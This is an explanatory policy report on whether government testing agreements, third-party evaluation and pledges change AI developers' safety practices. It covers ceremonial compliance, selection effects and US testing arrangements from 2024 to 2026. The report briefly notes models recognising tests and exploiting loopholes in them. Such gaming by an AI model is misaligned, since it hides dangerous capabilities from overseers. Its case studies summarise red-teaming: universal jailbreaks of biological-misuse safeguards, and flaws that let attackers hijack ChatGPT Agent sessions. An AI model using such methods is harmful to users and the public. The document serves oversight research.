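# Whether outside endorsement and testing agreements change AI developers' safety practices

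## Kinds of outside endorsement and how to tell whether they change practice

A fairly small number of organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the general-purpose AI models on which chatbots, coding tools and a growing share of office work depend. This report calls them *developers* to distinguish them from most AI companies, which build on models that others have trained. Since 2023 the leading developers have made various arrangements with outsiders on the safety of their models. They let government bodies and private evaluators test the models, write papers with academics and sign public pledges.

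An arrangement of this kind may change what the developer does. For example, a tester may find a way around a filter, and engineers may repair it before the model goes on sale. An arrangement that changes nothing may still benefit the developer, because customers, investors and legislators take the name of a government or a university as a sign of quality. An *outside endorsement* is a tie to a respected body that others may read in this way. It helps young developers most (those founded in 2021 or later), because they have little record to judge. A tie can both change practice and serve as an endorsement. The two effects are hard to tell apart when the tie is announced, and both parties have reasons to call it a success.

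### What there is to test

A *model evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations broadly, as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impact, before or after release. Testers might set a model a series of break-in exercises on a practice network and count how many it finishes. In an uplift study, they compare how far people get with a task with and without the model's help. In red-teaming, they attack the model themselves, trying prompt after prompt until it does something its developer has trained it not to do.

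A *safeguard* is any measure the developer uses to prevent harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or monitoring for accounts that misuse the service. The developer describes its tests and safeguards in a *system card* (or *model card*), a report it publishes with the model.

A *safety framework* is a policy in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises the account of the AI policy researcher Holden Karnofsky, who reduced such policies to the conditional "if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place". Readers can learn from a framework what ought to happen and from a system card what the developer reports to have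 happened, but only someone with access can check one against the other.

### Four kinds of tie

In a *testing agreement*, which may be a contract or a memorandum, a developer lets a government body test its models, often before release. The main testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. The American centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 CAISSI. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes its agreements as voluntary. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are typical. They provide for evaluations before release and for research,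 according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may hand over models with reduced safeguards or none. The tester thus gets earlier and less restricted access than ordinary customers, and the developer gets specialist testing and a public association with a government.

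*Third-party evaluation* is testing or review of a model or a developer's practices by people the developer does not employ. This includes government testers, though people mostly associate the term with private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from verification, either of which "testing" can mean. Evaluation is measuring or analysing something, while verification is confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's claim that a safeguard is running. An audit may involve both, and systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims.

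They say the developer can gain early warning of costly failures, the trust of hesitant customers and possibly evidence to use in court. The evaluator gets to see information that is not public, but under custom contracts whose terms are rarely published, and the developer can have a large say in when the work happens, what it covers and what is released. Many of these authors work for organisations that carry out such evaluations and would benefit from deeper access, so they have an interest in recommending it, but they are also well placed to know what the contracts allow. The outsider with the most access is the *embedded evaluator*, whose access to internal systems, staff and documents is close to an employee's.

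*Co-authored research* consists of papers that a developer's staff write with academics or an outside institute. The academics get a publication and access to models, data or computing power that they could not otherwise obtain. The developer gets new ideas, some criticism of its methods, and a university's name on the paper. The research may not change the developer's products, since even an excellent paper can concern a method that the developer never uses.

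A *public pledge* is a developer's promise to governments or the public that it will do certain things. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats the main ones, the commitments that companies made at the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit, as the weakest of the arrangements it examines, because there is no forum where a developer must justify its safety decisions. A developer gets credit for a pledge as soon as it makes one. Outsiders can cite the text later, but the pledge need not give them access to anything.

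### Ceremonial compliance

The standard account of how an organisation can adopt a practice without really doing it comes from sociology. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why schools, hospitals and firms accumulate departments, policies and programmes that often have little bearing on the work. They answered that these structures confer legitimacy. Society regards them as proper, so an organisation that has them gets money and the benefit of the doubt more easily, and one that lacks them looks negligent, whether or not the structures work.

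Their clearest example is the No Smoking sign, which a firm needs to avoid a charge of negligence whether or not anybody enforces the rule. Similarly, they say econometric analyses help to win over investors even if no one reads or believes them. They also count endorsements by important people and the Nobel Prize among the outside marks of worth that organisations become sensitive to. *Ceremonial compliance* means adopting the visible form of a practice while the underlying work stays the same.

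On Meyer and Rowan's theory, organisations practise *decoupling*, letting their daily work diverge from their formal structure. They leave goals vague, delegate to professionals and limit inspection, since a real inspection would put the inconsistency on record. Meyer and Rowan thought that outside bodies such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments would not prevent this, because they also often accept credentials at face value, which is more stable and certain than relying on inspection. A government tester could in principle do the same, so its involvement alone does not show how closely it inspects.

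They also expected ceremony to flourish where output is hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car, but a high-school graduate is harder to discredit through legal action. The safety of an AI model seems closer to the graduate's case, because outsiders can't distinguish a filter that nobody can get round from one that nobody has got round yet.

Meyer and Rowan say that the confidence such organisations generate is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff behind the façade often work hard to make things function. Their account is so far only a theory. The paper offers propositions and suggests ways to test them, but does not measure how often ceremony displaces work. An investigator can use it to decide what to look for in a testing agreement, but not as evidence of what is there.

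### Policy without practice, and practice without result

By 2012, "decoupling" had come to mean only a gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this usage hid a second gap that had become more common and did more damage. An organisation may carry out its policy faithfully, yet the practice may do little for its intended goal. They argued that when people try to monitor and evaluate such work, internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources shift away from the core purpose.

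AI has examples of both. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. If a team gives in at a developer whose safety framework promises thorough testing before release, the policy remains in place but the testing has not been done. This is consistent with an argument by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports, that developers have a strong incentive to comply superficially because pausing development is very expensive.

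A developer can also follow good safety practices without getting the intended result. Suppose it runs every test in its framework, an outsider watches, and the system card is honest. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. If a model performs differently because it has recognised a test, a dangerous capability can still reach the public undetected, even though nobody has cheated or broken a promise. Stricter enforcement would make developers run tests they might otherwise skip, but it wouldn't stop models from recognising those tests.

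A study of charities gives some idea of how often the two gaps occur. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly sampled charities in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic planning, a business practice that funders had begun to demand. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first, and 80 of the interviews had enough detail to classify. In 24 of the 80, the plan had no effect on daily work, and one was described as a "doorstop". In 49, planning had become routine. The paper calls this larger group "symbolic implementation" because the link between planning and a charity's real purpose is uncertain. The coding recorded whether planning changed routines, so the 49 cases show that the practice took hold but not whether it benefited the charities' clients.

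Their figures on motive are perhaps more useful. In 71 of the 80 cases, the leader gave what the authors call an opportunistic reason for planning, very often that a funder wanted a plan. Since 49 of the 80 charities made planning routine, at least 40 of those 49 must have had an opportunistic reason. A developer that signs an agreement for appearances might likewise end up doing the work. *Make way for the algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar outcome in a sales organisation, where staff who disliked a new algorithmic technology pretended to go along with it, and their pretence unintentionally led to its full adoption.

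Sincere plans can also fail to change practice. One charity in the planning study, a support group for people with infertility, made plans in earnest but then found that it could not afford to hire anyone to carry them out. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinationals and likewise found that a gap between policy and practice can be deliberate or can emerge where nobody coordinates the response. Motives, sincere or not, are therefore a poor guide to whether practice will change, and it is better to ask what happened after the signing.

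### The steps of evidence

*Substantive change* would count against the ceremonial reading. It means a fix, a delay or a new routine that would not have happened without the outside tie. Evidence of such change comes in steps.

1. The parties announce a tie.
2. The developer gives access.
3. The outsider finds a problem.
4. The developer fixes it.
5. An outsider confirms the fix.
6. A release or a standing routine changes.
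7. The change lasts once attention fades.

Evidence that an early step happened does not show that a later one did, because something different can go wrong at each step. A developer can announce an agreement but give testers access only to the product that customers already use. Testers with good access may find no problem because the model is sound, because they had only four days, or because the model detected the test. If they do find a problem, it may go unpublished, and Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders usually cannot tell whether someone has softened or withheld a negative finding.

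Fixes can also be misleading evidence that a developer's practice has changed. Suppose testers get past a filter with a certain set of prompts and the developer blocks those prompts. The developer can truthfully report a fix, even though rewording the prompts still gets past the filter. Only a retest would show this. Even if the fix is sound, the next model may be released with the same weakness because nobody changed the routine that let it through.

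Safety routines also weaken over time. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, developers revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, and when one weakens its standards, the others face a market incentive to follow. Even when commitments stay the same, an audit can become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that models and the software around them change so often that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

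An announcement can be unlikely to lead to lasting change even if each step in between is likely. If each of the six steps after the announcement had an 80% chance of following from the one before (an invented figure), the chance of reaching a lasting change would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Someone who inferred lasting change from the announcement alone would be wrong about three times in four.

Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing by UK AISI and CAISI that identified safety issues, which developers addressed before release. This is much better evidence than an announcement because it includes the fix. It does not by itself establish that anyone retested the fixes, or that the developers would have missed the issues on their own. The steps can also come in a different order, as when a developer postpones a release before anyone has confirmed a repair. Because much of this work is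 done under confidential contracts, silence about a later step is weak evidence that it never happened.

### Why comparing signers with non-signers misleads

Comparing developers that signed an agreement with those that didn't sign cannot show whether the agreement changed their practices, because developers choose whether to sign. The two groups may have differed before anyone signed. Such a difference is called a *selection effect*, and it can account for all of an apparent benefit.

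Imagine ten developers. Five are careful, and each of these publishes its test results with probability 0.9. The other five are careless and do so with probability 0.2. Four careful developers and one careless one now sign an agreement that has no effect whatever on anybody. The expected rates of publication are:

- signers: (4 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2) / 5 = 3.8 / 5 = 76%
- non-signers: (1 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 1.7 / 5 = 34%

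In this example, signers publish at more than twice the rate of non-signers, a gap of 42 percentage points, even though the agreement has no effect. The gap exists only because more of the signers are careful. Careful signers and the careful non-signer publish at the same rate, 90%, and careless developers publish at 20% whether or not they signed. With real developers, nobody can see which ones are careful, so this comparison can't be made.

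The error can also run in the other direction. Suppose four careless developers and one careful one sign, because careless developers need the good name more, and the agreement raises a careless signer's probability of publishing from 0.2 to 0.5. Signers now publish at (0.9 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 58%, and non-signers at (4 × 0.9 + 0.2) / 5 = 76%. The agreement looks harmful because signers publish less often than non-signers, even though it raised the signers' rate from 34% to 58%. The direction of the bias depends on who signs and why, so one cannot correct for it by reducing every favourable comparison by a standard amount.

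Selection of this kind occurs among charities. Bromley and colleagues found that those with a strategic plan were also larger, had more paid staff and more varied funding, and had leaders with managerial training. Anyone who credited the plan with whatever else those charities did well would have been crediting it with the effects of their size and money. Brundage and colleagues worry that if only some AI developers take part in audits, the responsible ones will bear the cost while the weakest go unexamined, and the ten developers roughly fit this pattern.

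### What better evidence looks like

The most practical way to improve the evidence is to record the dates of fixes. Suppose the record shows that testers reported a weakness, that the developer changed the safeguard a week later, and that the same testers then tried to exploit the weakness again and failed. The developer's arrangement with the testers is then a plausible cause of the change. The case is stronger if the developer's own staff had looked for such weaknesses and missed this one, and weaker if they had already planned the repair. Dates are necessary for judging whether the arrangement caused the change, but they are not sufficient.

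Comparing the same developer before and after signing removes the effect of fixed differences between developers, such as how careful they are, but other things also change in the meantime. In the earlier example, where the agreement has no effect, suppose a new law raises every developer's probability of publishing by ten points. Signers go from 76% to 86%, and in a study of signers alone the agreement would appear to have caused the rise. Non-signers go from 34% to 44% over the same period. Subtracting their change from the signers' change gives the right answer, zero, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is shaky if developers tend to sign just when they are improving anyway.

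Random assignment can separate the effect of an agreement from existing differences between developers. If a lottery decided which five of the ten developers came under the agreement, each group would have an expected publication rate of 55%, and a persistent difference between groups over many such lotteries would have to come from the agreement. Researchers have run experiments of this sort on auditors in other industries. A single lottery among ten developers would still be imprecise, because 52 of the 252 ways to pick five, about one in five, put at least four of the five careful developers in the same group. A tester short of staff could do better by randomizing smaller units, such as which of a developer's safeguards to attack first. It could later run the same attack on all the safeguards and compare how well the ones it had already tested held up against the rest.

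## The US government's testing agreements, 2024 to 2026

On 29 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. These were the first testing agreements between the US government and AI developers. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. It would also work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, which presumably means a developer could stop sending models.

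The Trump administration kept the institute, which the Biden administration had created in 2023, but changed its purpose. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", and the department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Some of its other new duties were more about competition, such as comparing American models with those of adversaries and resisting foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome.

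NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an early public report from this mission, found that the Chinese developer's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI didn't need an agreement to test DeepSeek's models because they are open, meaning anyone can download and run them. It needs one to get access to a closed model before release, or to a version of any model without safeguards if the developer keeps that version private.

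### The agreements of May 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became CAISI's director and lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were uneasy about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the job. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him.

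On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. All five developers now let the centre test models before and after release. NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. If the count starts with the 2024 memoranda, that is about two a month.

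Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model trained to refuse to write attack code will do badly on a hacking test, even if it would do well once someone got around the refusal, so a tester who sees only the public version can confuse a weak model with a well-guarded one. Testers can measure what a model is capable of by testing it without safeguards, and check how well the safeguards hold by testing it with them.

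Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through a group of government specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the unclassified work that Lutnick had assigned to CAISI a year earlier. There, testers can use secret knowledge, such as how foreign intelligence services break into networks, but they may be unable to publish what they find or even explain it fully to the developer's engineers.

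These terms are public because NIST summarised them in its announcement, which does not reproduce the agreements. The announcement gives no minimum testing period, no deadline for a developer to respond to a finding, and no rule on who decides whether a result is published. Officials did not identify the models they had tested or explain what they had renegotiated, according to the Romanian daily Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, though OpenAI confirmed that it had handed over GPT-5.5 for national security testing before release. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that CAISI had technical and national security expertise that complemented the company's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Google declined to comment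 further.

### What the agreements leave out

The published terms do not require developers to take part. They set no result that a model must achieve before it goes on sale, and they give CAISI no power to delay a release. If CAISI's testers find a serious weakness a week before launch, the published terms allow the developer to fix it, postpone the launch, or release the model anyway. The May announcement accordingly uses the phrase "voluntary product improvements".

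Five weeks later, the government showed that it does have ways to stop a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department let a set of trusted partners back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. This account comes from the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which five Democratic senators sent to the administration in August. They wrote that officials had first cited an undisclosed security concern and later described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration.

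None of this happened under the testing agreements, but it bears on how voluntary they are. CAISI belongs to the same department that shut off Anthropic's models, and a developer may well have that in mind when it receives a suggestion from CAISI's testers. The senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they request changes to a model, formally or informally, while an export control may be coming. Their question doesn't show that officials have made such requests. If they have, some improvements that seem to result from a testing agreement were responses to a threat, and the agreement deserves less credit for them.

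### Executive Order 14409

By the time of the Anthropic order, President Trump had already signed a new scheme for testing models. Anthropic's earlier Mythos model had proved extremely good at finding security holes in networks, which alarmed governments and banks. Officials considered requiring government approval of new models, and an early draft gave the government 90 days to review each one. Trump put off a signing planned for late May, saying the order might hurt the United States in its race with China. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised objections with him in person. The version Trump signed on 2 June was voluntary and cut the review to 30 days at most, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

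The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to do two things. They were to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models those are, after consulting other officials. The agencies were also to design, with developers, a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

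- ask whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before public release. Press accounts generally describe the period as ending at public release, so the government could see a model earlier than they suggest.

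The threshold determines which models the government asks to see, and crossing it doesn't mean a model has failed a safety standard. The order specifies no result that would block a release, and Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order's benchmark covers only hacking, whereas CAISI's mission includes biological and chemical weapons. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although it requires the agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the scheme as voluntary in form but with a good deal of new institutional machinery, including a review window that the government manages.

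*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside the agency to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure premises and take no money from the developers, do the assessment, while the government keeps the final decision. This would add a second technical opinion without publishing anything secret. But these centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

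### The August framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the deadline, but it did not publish the text. The order is thus the only official text on what the framework should contain, and everything more specific comes from unnamed people who talked to reporters. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. It also pointed out that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official replied that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished as of 10 September.

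Officials went through the document with companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, gives the fullest account of the framework's terms. A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though the framework doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the review, the government keeps the model in high-security storage, restricts which of its employees can use it and logs who does. Officials from several agencies take part, rather than a single office. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to send versions close to the finished product. Testing a near-final version gives results that apply to what customers will get, but it leaves little time for changes. A developer with 30 days or less can probably adjust a filter but would struggle to retrain a large model.

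The framework does not cover open models. This is odd if the aim is to catch dangers before release, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. In a July assessment of the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, NIST (2026) itself warned that people who run such a model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, however robust.

According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Both can be right if the companies agreed at the meeting but signed nothing. The companies left without a copy of the final document, which officials had forbidden them to scan or photograph, and in September they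 were more or less relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. One of its sources paraphrased the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean", and its sources still did not know how a company should approach the government or who would review its model.

Companies that were not invited knew even less. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that these companies and America's allies would have to guess at the contents, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said the companies would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Many developers with less advanced models will probably never qualify, so they can't get whatever credit comes from taking part, however careful they are. Comparing participants with non-participants would then largely mean comparing developers of strong models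 with developers of weak ones, a selection effect unrelated to their attitudes to safety.

It is unclear how the framework fits with the CAISI agreements. Semafor's sources expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, and by October CAISI had some role in it. The order does not change the agreements' published terms, so a developer might in principle deal with CAISI on biological risks and with the NSA on hacking.

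### The halt to public reports

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the order took effect. The report, republished in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited people familiar with the matter, who said the White House had also told CAISI to take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued testing models internally.

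Officially, the halt was a pause during implementation, but some officials saw it as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model evaluation. They also resented that the order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman responded that the whole administration was working closely together. In October, CNA, relaying a Reuters summary of an article in The Information, reported that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to co-manage the centre. If so, Cairncross was already one of its managers when he told it to stop publishing, which complicates the turf-war explanation.

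Despite the halt, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July. The same month it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a joint report with the British institute on another Chinese model. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, still saw a gap in this work. Khanna (2026) cited reports that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under the AI Action Plan it was supposed to study them and publish as appropriate.

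The complaints came from both parties. In late June a Republican senator, Ted Budd, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible. Budd supported the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He added that CAISI had published its research on DeepSeek's security flaws so that developers and businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

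### A small centre moves closer to the White House

Fall resigned as director in July, after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). By October, the centre had its present name, CAISSI. That month, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the move was needed.

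The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported on 8 November that the centre still had no permanent head. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Tom's Hardware noted in May that Congress had passed no law establishing the centre, so a secretary or president can reshape it at will, and both had done so by then.

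Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that a position closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Developers might take a tester with access to the president more seriously, even as the public has less reason to trust its reports. Burns's removal lends the critics' worry some support because it suggests that the White House was willing to choose who ran the body that tests all developers on the basis of a quarrel with one of them.

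### Why OpenAI defended the centre

OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, was lobbying to strengthen the centre while the White House was restraining it. In the week of the order, OpenAI published a policy blueprint asking for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated testing and had good relationships with the leading companies. According to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, OpenAI also discussed with officials the importance of preserving the centre's power.

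The simplest explanation is that OpenAI finds the testing useful, since it would otherwise have little reason to ask for a better-funded CAISI. But OpenAI's alternative in June was the security agencies, and a bigger CAISI would be a welcome substitute for them. Analysts told the newspaper that companies might worry about national security officials judging a model risky and slowing its release. CAISI has no power to slow a release, and OpenAI had worked with it since 2024. Sacks, by contrast, warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment whoever ran it.

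Public credit is another possible motive. A civilian body that publishes reports can improve a developer's reputation in a way that a classified review cannot, so OpenAI would have a reason to want CAISI's public work back even if the tests had never changed one of its models. The timing of the lobbying fits a wish to avoid the security agencies slightly better than it fits the other explanations, though OpenAI would have had reason to speak up that week under any of them. The lobbying is good evidence that OpenAI values its relationship with CAISI, but weak evidence of how that relationship affects its practices.

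### Does the testing improve models and inform the government?

NIST claims that the agreements drive voluntary improvements and give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do. The second claim is easier to believe, because officials could not learn how an unreleased model behaves without its safeguards unless a developer let them try it, and they must have learned something from more than 40 evaluations. But the agreements are not the government's only source of information, since the NSA kept working with Anthropic throughout the company's dispute with the Pentagon, according to Business Standard.

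It is less certain whether the knowledge reaches the people who make decisions. The section on AI threats in a national security memorandum that the White House published in June mentioned security officials but not CAISI. The Commerce Department relied on a jailbreak finding when it acted against Anthropic that month, but the senators' letter does not give the finding's source. If the finding came from CAISI, the testing had a very large effect on a developer, through a power that is not in the agreements.

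NIST claimed voluntary improvements in its May announcement but gave no example of a change and did not say how many evaluations had led to one. The number of evaluations shows that developers gave access and that testers used it, but not how often the testers found a problem, whether the developer fixed it, or whether anyone checked again. The claim is still plausible, because a developer warned privately of a flaw in its product usually has good commercial reasons to fix it. Those reasons would exist without an agreement, so the agreement's contribution is the warning, and its value depends on how often CAISI finds something that the developer's own testers missed.

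### Can outsiders still tell?

The opposite complaint is that secrecy has made the testing impossible to judge. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, objected in August that a hidden framework would not disclose its criteria, the companies it covers, its trusted partners or the reasoning behind its results. This objection is largely right about the framework. An outsider who learned that a model had been reviewed would not know what the reviewers had tried or whether the results worried them.

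The complaint needs some qualification for the CAISI agreements. Even before June, the centre's announcements left out most of what outsiders would need to tell whether a finding led to a fix. Capability reports would not have filled that gap, because a model's score on a hacking test does not show whether its developer changed anything. The centre did publish reports in July, but they covered Chinese models, whose developers are not among the five with announced agreements. When CAISI tests an American model in private, the public now depends mainly on the developer's own account, which the developer has an interest in making favourable.

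There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret, since developers could train their models to a published hacking benchmark and detailed findings could help attackers. Publishing totals would be much less risky. In May, CAISI released the number of evaluations it had finished. It could update that number each year and add how many evaluations found a serious weakness, how many of those weaknesses the developer fixed before release, and how many fixes held up against a second attempt, without naming a model or describing an attack.

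## Weaknesses found by government testers and what developers fixed

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of weaknesses government testers had found in its systems. The companies named kinds of weakness and described repairs, which NIST leaves out when it announces testing agreements. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* referred readers to the two company posts for the findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same, and credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". Both governments would probably have objected to a plain falsehood, so their endorsement is some evidence that the companies' accounts are accurate, but neither published its own findings for readers to compare with those accounts.

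### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that carries out tasks for a user by operating a browser on a remote computer, and that can connect to services such as Google Drive. An attacker who takes over the agent could use any of the user's accounts that it is logged in to, as well as extract bad answers.

CAISI got early access to OpenAI's agent before its release in July 2025 and used it to learn how the system worked. It then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless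 to attackers, but it later developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. It reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

This case has the clearest link between a government finding and a repair. CAISI found specific flaws that OpenAI's own testing had missed, and OpenAI fixed them at once. OpenAI does not mention a retest by CAISI, but that matters less here than it would for a filter, because an engineer can check this kind of repair by running the same attack again. But the product was already on sale when CAISI found the flaws. Early access had not been enough to catch them, and customers were exposed until the testers returned to the finished version.

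### Three months on biological misuse

UK AISI's work with OpenAI in the same period lasted much longer. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, its testers attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. They looked for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get past safeguards on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. Someone trying to make a weapon would probably need help with many steps, so a method that works on only one request would be far less useful.

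OpenAI gave the testers its internal policy on biological misuse, prototypes of its safeguards, and models with some guardrails removed. It also let them read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off selected defences so the testers could study one layer at a time, and it disabled the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI doesn't say how long any of the repairs took, but it describes the kinds it made. In some cases engineers changed the product, including a set of faulty settings that let harmful material past moderation. In others they corrected how the system enforced its policy or gave extra training to the *classifiers*, the models that sort harmful content from harmless. OpenAI also began testing its monitors against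 a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found. These tests could remain useful longer than the individual repairs if OpenAI keeps running them on new versions.

The testers attacked again after each round of changes, so they could check whether the repairs held. According to OpenAI, they concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. A real attacker would therefore probably have lost the account before finishing one. This conclusion also means that UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks in August. OpenAI published no figures, such as the hours an attack took in May and in August, that would show outsiders how much harder attacks had become.

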